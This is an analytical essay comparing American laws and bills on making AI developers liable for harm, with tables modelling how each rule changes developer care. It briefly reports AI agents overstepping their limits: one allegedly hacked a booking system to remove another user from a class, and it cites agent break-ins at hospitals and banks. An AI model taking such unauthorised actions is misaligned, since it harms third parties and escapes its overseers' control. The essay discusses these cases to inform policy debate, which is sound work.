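A legislature that wants developers to pay for harm has to decide what a victim or an official must prove. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian case in which a user wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. His AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed someone else to make room for him. A court could make the developer pay simply because its agent did harm. It could instead ask whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions against hacking, or only whether it had published a safety report.

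The table sorts American laws and bills by what they require someone to observe. Several bills mix strict liability with fault, so they appear separately.

| What somebody must observe | Law or bill | When the developer pays | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and causation | New Jersey A5607 | Its chatbot injures a user; a defect may also be necessary | In an Assembly committee, November 2026 |
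| Harm, causation and a defect or fault | AI LEAD Act (Senate) | The system is defective, or the developer was careless or broke a warranty | Introduced September 2025, not law |
| Harm, causation and a defect or fault | Trump America AI Act (Senate) | Much the same | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Harm and causation, perhaps fault | CLAIM Act (House) | The developer's AI agent harms someone; the role of fault is uncertain | Draft, October 2026 |
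| Quality of safeguards | California SB 1047 | It failed to take reasonable care against catastrophes | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Quality of safeguards | AI Agent Accountability Act (Senate) | It lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking | Announced October 2026, not law |
| Documents, then recklessness | Illinois SB 3444 | It published no safety report, or acted recklessly or intentionally | Proposed, not law |
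| A certificate | California SB 813 | Depends on what a certificate counts for in court | Signed September 2026 |
| Documents and outside reviews | FRONTIER Act (House) | It breaks its duties to publish, report or submit to review | In committee, September 2026 |

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing bills on testing and company liability for the Congress that meets in January.

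### Harm and causation

New Jersey's A5607 comes closest to strict liability as economists use the term. According to Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026), a chatbot provider would be liable for any injury a user suffers from using its chatbot, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. New Jersey already has strict liability for products, but a plaintiff has to prove a defect, and a manufacturer can defeat some claims by showing that no practical safer design existed. The bill does not make clear whether either rule would still apply.

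That omission could determine how careful developers are. If victims have to prove only that the chatbot injured them, the developer in the running example pays for every accident and takes high care. If they also have to show that a practical safer design existed, the developer pays for only some accidents and may take less care, just as it takes less care when victims can't trace all the harm.

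The bill protects only users. It does not cover non-users such as the person who lost a place in the fitness class or a hospital attacked with AI-written malware, even though harm to strangers is the best reason for liability. So the strictest rule in the table protects people who can already put some pressure on developers by choosing another product, though that pressure may be weak, especially when the users are children.

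It might also be too broad. Suppose a chatbot suggests a good route for a run, and the user trips on a kerb and sprains an ankle. Read literally, "any injury" from using the chatbot could include the sprain, although testing could not have prevented it. A provider that had to pay for such accidents might refuse to answer useful questions about exercise or medicine.

The definition of a provider covers businesses that only make a chatbot available, so a shop could be liable for a customer-service assistant that runs on another company's model. The developer can retrain the model and the shop can't, but the shop's liability would affect the developer only if the shop had an indemnity from the developer, could sue it, or took its business elsewhere when the developer was careless.

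The bill would also stop providers from keeping chat logs for more than two years, except where the law requires it. This protects privacy, but a log is often the best proof of what a chatbot told someone before an injury. The right to download one's own logs would help victims who used it before the provider deleted them.

### Strict liability that depends on a defect

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would expose developers to claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty over harms that include physical injury, financial loss and psychological anguish, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and similarly combine claims that depend on a lack of reasonable care with a strict-liability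 claim for systems in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

The word "strict" can be misleading here. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay critical of broad liability for software, explains that the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential guide for American judges, changed the test for a defective design in 1998. Courts using the new test weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which makes the claim more like negligence. The plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

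A defect test can still hold a developer liable for some lapses in care that a negligence test would miss, because it concerns the product and not the developer's conduct. Suppose an AI agent causes an accident through a fault that three months of searching would have found and a day's work would have fixed. The plaintiff needn't show how long the researchers searched, because she can have an expert repair the fault and present the repaired model as the alternative design. But if nobody yet knows how to prevent that kind of fault, she has no alternative to present, and the test gives the developer no reason to pay for research that might find a way.

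Blackburn's draft makes an exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs, for which the plaintiff would not have to prove that an alternative existed. An agent that often broke into strangers' computers might qualify, even if every developer's agents did the same, but one that did so once in ten million tasks probably would not.

The draft also covers cases where one of the companies at fault cannot pay. If a developer and the business deploying its system both contributed to the harm, they would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the full amount from either. If a court blamed the developer for 40% of an accident and a bankrupt start-up for the rest, victims could still collect everything from the developer. If each company owed only its own share, victims would get 40%, and a strictly liable developer in the running example would take no care if it expected to pay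 so little.

The CLAIM Act, draft legislation that Representative Lori Trahan released on 7 October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu 2026). Unlike New Jersey's bill, it is therefore meant to help people in the hospital's position. A bill can make suits easier by removing the need to prove fault, by making the developer prove that it was careful, or just by confirming that victims may sue. Only removing the need to prove fault would give a developer a reason to take care that courts cannot observe.

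### The quality of safeguards

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and the state's attorney general could have sued those that did not. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

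The bill rightly names the rigour of the investigation, a kind of care that outsiders find hard to judge. But a court would still have had to judge it from the developer's files. The court would also have compared the developer's protocol with those of similar companies, but it could not have detected a shortfall that way if they all did too little of the same hidden research.

Two years later, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act after developers disclosed a series of break-ins by their agents. According to MeriTalk, the bill would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking. Anyone who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop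 offences. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they planned to introduce it.

The bill would give AI companies an incentive to adopt safeguards that a court would regard as reasonable, which is narrower than the "every incentive to keep their products safe" that Hawley described. Fathom's *Do AI Developers Have a Duty to Keep* explains that courts judge reasonableness by how likely and how severe the harm was, and how burdensome further precautions would have been. After a break-in, a court could find out whether the developer had isolated its agents, monitored them and limited their access to the internet. Finding out whether engineers had spent a month or an afternoon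 trying to defeat those safeguards would be much harder. In the running example, the developer would take only moderate care.

The bill's knowledge requirement gives developers another reason to avoid tests that could produce unfavorable results. The phrase "had reason to know" reduces the benefit of not testing, since a court could point to what similar models were able to do. It is less effective for abilities that nobody has discovered yet, where testing is most valuable.

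Murphy said the bill would make the heads of AI companies develop responsibly or face prison. But prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, so they need stronger evidence about a developer's care than a victim suing for damages does.

### Documents and certificates

Illinois SB 3444 would protect a developer from liability for catastrophes if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. The bill covers accidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1bn of property damage. Anyone can check whether a developer has published the reports. If it has, victims would have to prove recklessness to hold it liable, which usually means proving that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

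Suppose the report costs $1m a year. Whether or not a court would regard skipping the named tests as reckless, the developer in the running example publishes the report. It also takes moderate care if a court would regard skipping them as reckless. Otherwise it does nothing else, because it will owe nothing after a $2bn accident. A report that honestly described how little testing the developer had done might help victims prove recklessness, so the developer would have a reason to keep it vague.

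The size threshold could also discourage useful precautions. Suppose a shutdown system would reduce the damage from a runaway agent from $2bn to $900m, with no deaths in either case. Without the system, the accident is large enough for the shield to apply, so the developer owes nothing. With it, the accident falls below the threshold and the developer may owe $900m under ordinary law, so the developer would do better financially by leaving the system out.

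California's SB 813 relies on independent organisations to certify developers. An early version would have given certified developers a defence in injury suits, and the effect of the signed text depends first on whether any of that defence remains. If it does, a certified developer has little reason to do anything the certifier doesn't check. Otherwise, the certificate works like a safety standard, and developers keep whatever reason ordinary liability law gives them to take further care.

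A defence based on a certificate would do the most damage alongside strict liability. Under negligence, a developer already tends to take only the care that a court can see, so a certificate that required the same care would do less damage. It would still prevent a court from investigating more closely after an accident if it ended the case early.

The next table applies these rules to the running example. It assumes the developer could pay $2bn, victims can trace every accident, and the certificate requires the named tests and costs nothing extra.

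| Rule | What the developer does | Yearly chance of an accident | Yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for all harm caused | High care | 1% | $55m |
| Pay if safeguards were unreasonable, last $15m hidden | Moderate care | 2% | $60m |
| Report gives protection, but skipping tests is reckless | Report and moderate care | 2% | $61m |
| Report gives protection, and skipping tests is not reckless | Report only | 4% | $81m |
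| Certificate ends liability | Moderate care | 2% | $60m |
| Certificate with no defence, strict liability | High care | 1% | $55m |

The result in the fourth row is worse than having no law, by the cost of the report. The second and fifth rows have the same result only because the example assumes that courts and certifiers can observe developers' care equally well.

### Filings that leave liability alone

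The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte developed, would make companies that train frontier models disclose details of those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations check their work. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill was awaiting a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill began as part of a larger draft that would also override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. The wording of that provision could determine whether state negligence suits over careless testing survive, because such suits concern how a developer built its model.

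In October Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Only the department could try to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1bn in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. CNA adds that developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

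Critics attacked the draft for enforcing too little. According to Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad", while Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Bullock also saw improvements, such as giving auditors better access to information. He acknowledged that someone who expected the government to use shutdown powers against a company it disliked could have a reason to limit them.

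In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, and has a separate policy of its own. He takes this as a sign that a developer may prepare one document for the law and another "for real". An official who checks only the legal filing may learn little about how the company makes decisions, though having two documents does not show that either is false.

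Anthropic's proposals, at least, would not give developers immunity in return for filings. Anthropic (2026) proposes in its *Advanced AI Framework* that complying with federal rules should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company's draft bill preserves state common law on liability (quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He added that the bill's $1bn threshold limits when a court can stop a model, and does not excuse a company from paying for smaller harms.

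### What the companies want

Anthropic has changed its emphasis since 2024. That year, as Weil noted in his essay for the magazine Noema, its policy team wrote to California lawmakers opposing SB 1047. The team asked them to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, and to drop most penalties that applied before any harm. After amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

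Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants both liability and regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he rejects the idea that liability alone could ensure safety. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that companies should be responsible for harm "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", and that courts should divide responsibility by fault. He does not want compliance with AI legislation alone to protect companies from liability.

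This position is stronger than the Illinois shield, but in the running example, neither a regulator nor a court that judges reasonableness would give the developer a reason to spend the last $15m. The position also suits a company like Anthropic. A developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals would expect to win most negligence cases, but under strict liability it would pay whenever its models did harm.

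OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. It argues for this kind of law on the grounds that legislation should reduce the most serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. That argument doesn't require immunity, because a law could demand the same reports and still let victims sue. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the Senate hearing by saying the company wanted to work on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not mention liability (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

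### The Senate hearing and the case against liability

Hawley chaired that hearing on 30 September. He argued that an agent is a product, and that a company that makes one recklessly should be held responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. Senators from both parties argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks, Law360 reports. Hawley also opposed letting AI companies write their own regulations or exempting them from antitrust law.

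Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, went further than the senators' bill and recommended strict liability. LaCasse reports that he would apply it to developers and deployers for deaths and serious physical injuries from AI-related cyber incidents. He would also let victims sue over damage from AI hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Ohm warned that anti-hacking laws may require proof of intent, a standard designed for human criminals. If an agent breaks into a bank without being told to, its developer may not have intended the break-in.

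Ohm's strict liability would cover patients who died when an emergency room lost its computers, but not customers who couldn't reach their money after an attack on a bank, since nobody was physically hurt. Developers would therefore have more reason to look for hidden faults that could kill people than for those that could cause enormous financial losses. The distinction matters less if the same research finds both kinds.

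Most of the subcommittee's other Republicans worried more about falling behind China. Senator Joni Ernst acknowledged people's fears but said the country must continue to innovate, and Senator Rick Scott made a similar point. A rule that costs American developers money could help foreign rivals, especially if Americans harmed by those rivals can't collect damages from them. The strength of this objection depends on the rule. In the running example, the developer spends $15m more on care each year under strict liability than under a safety standard, and also pays an average of $20m a year in damages to people who would otherwise bear the loss themselves.

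Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* that relying heavily on tort law may be premature. He says that social norms around AI are still forming, and that judges without technical expertise could shape AI's development in unintended ways. He also worries that different rules in each state would hurt smaller developers. LawAI replies that he understates both the limits of federal regulation and the particular advantages of liability.

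Frazier's point about expertise is a stronger objection to the Hawley–Murphy bill than to strict liability. A judge needs to understand how engineers contain an agent to decide what safeguards were reasonable, but needs less expertise to decide only whether the agent broke into a hospital, although proving causation can also require experts.

Hyperdimensional warns more broadly that liability could halt the software industry's growth. It points out that COVID vaccines, rocket launches and internet services all developed with some protection from lawsuits. But regulators had to authorise the vaccines and license the launches, so in those cases the protection came with an ex-ante standard. Galasso and Luo found that medical malpractice suits encouraged new devices, which suggests that liability can promote innovation as well as prevent it.

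### Making hidden care easier to observe

Other witnesses at the hearing focused on what outsiders can see. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, wanted developers to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to alignment and control research. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, recommended that developers give independent researchers employee-level access throughout development and preserve readable records of their agents' reasoning.

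Amodei's proposals include embedded evaluators of this kind, who could narrow the gap in a fault-based rule. An evaluator who spends a year inside a company might learn that its researchers search for flaws only when someone is watching. If a court could hear that evidence, it could require high care, and a negligence rule would then lead the developer in the example to spend the full $35m.

Whether a court would hear what evaluators observe depends on the terms of their access. Anthropic's framework would forbid evaluators to reveal confidential information but otherwise generally leave them free to publish concerns about a developer's conduct. A developer that expects those concerns to reappear in a lawsuit has a reason to admit fewer evaluators and show them less. Mowshowitz says companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access employees have, partly to protect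 intellectual property. A law could require more access, but an official would then have to find out whether the evaluators were seeing everything.
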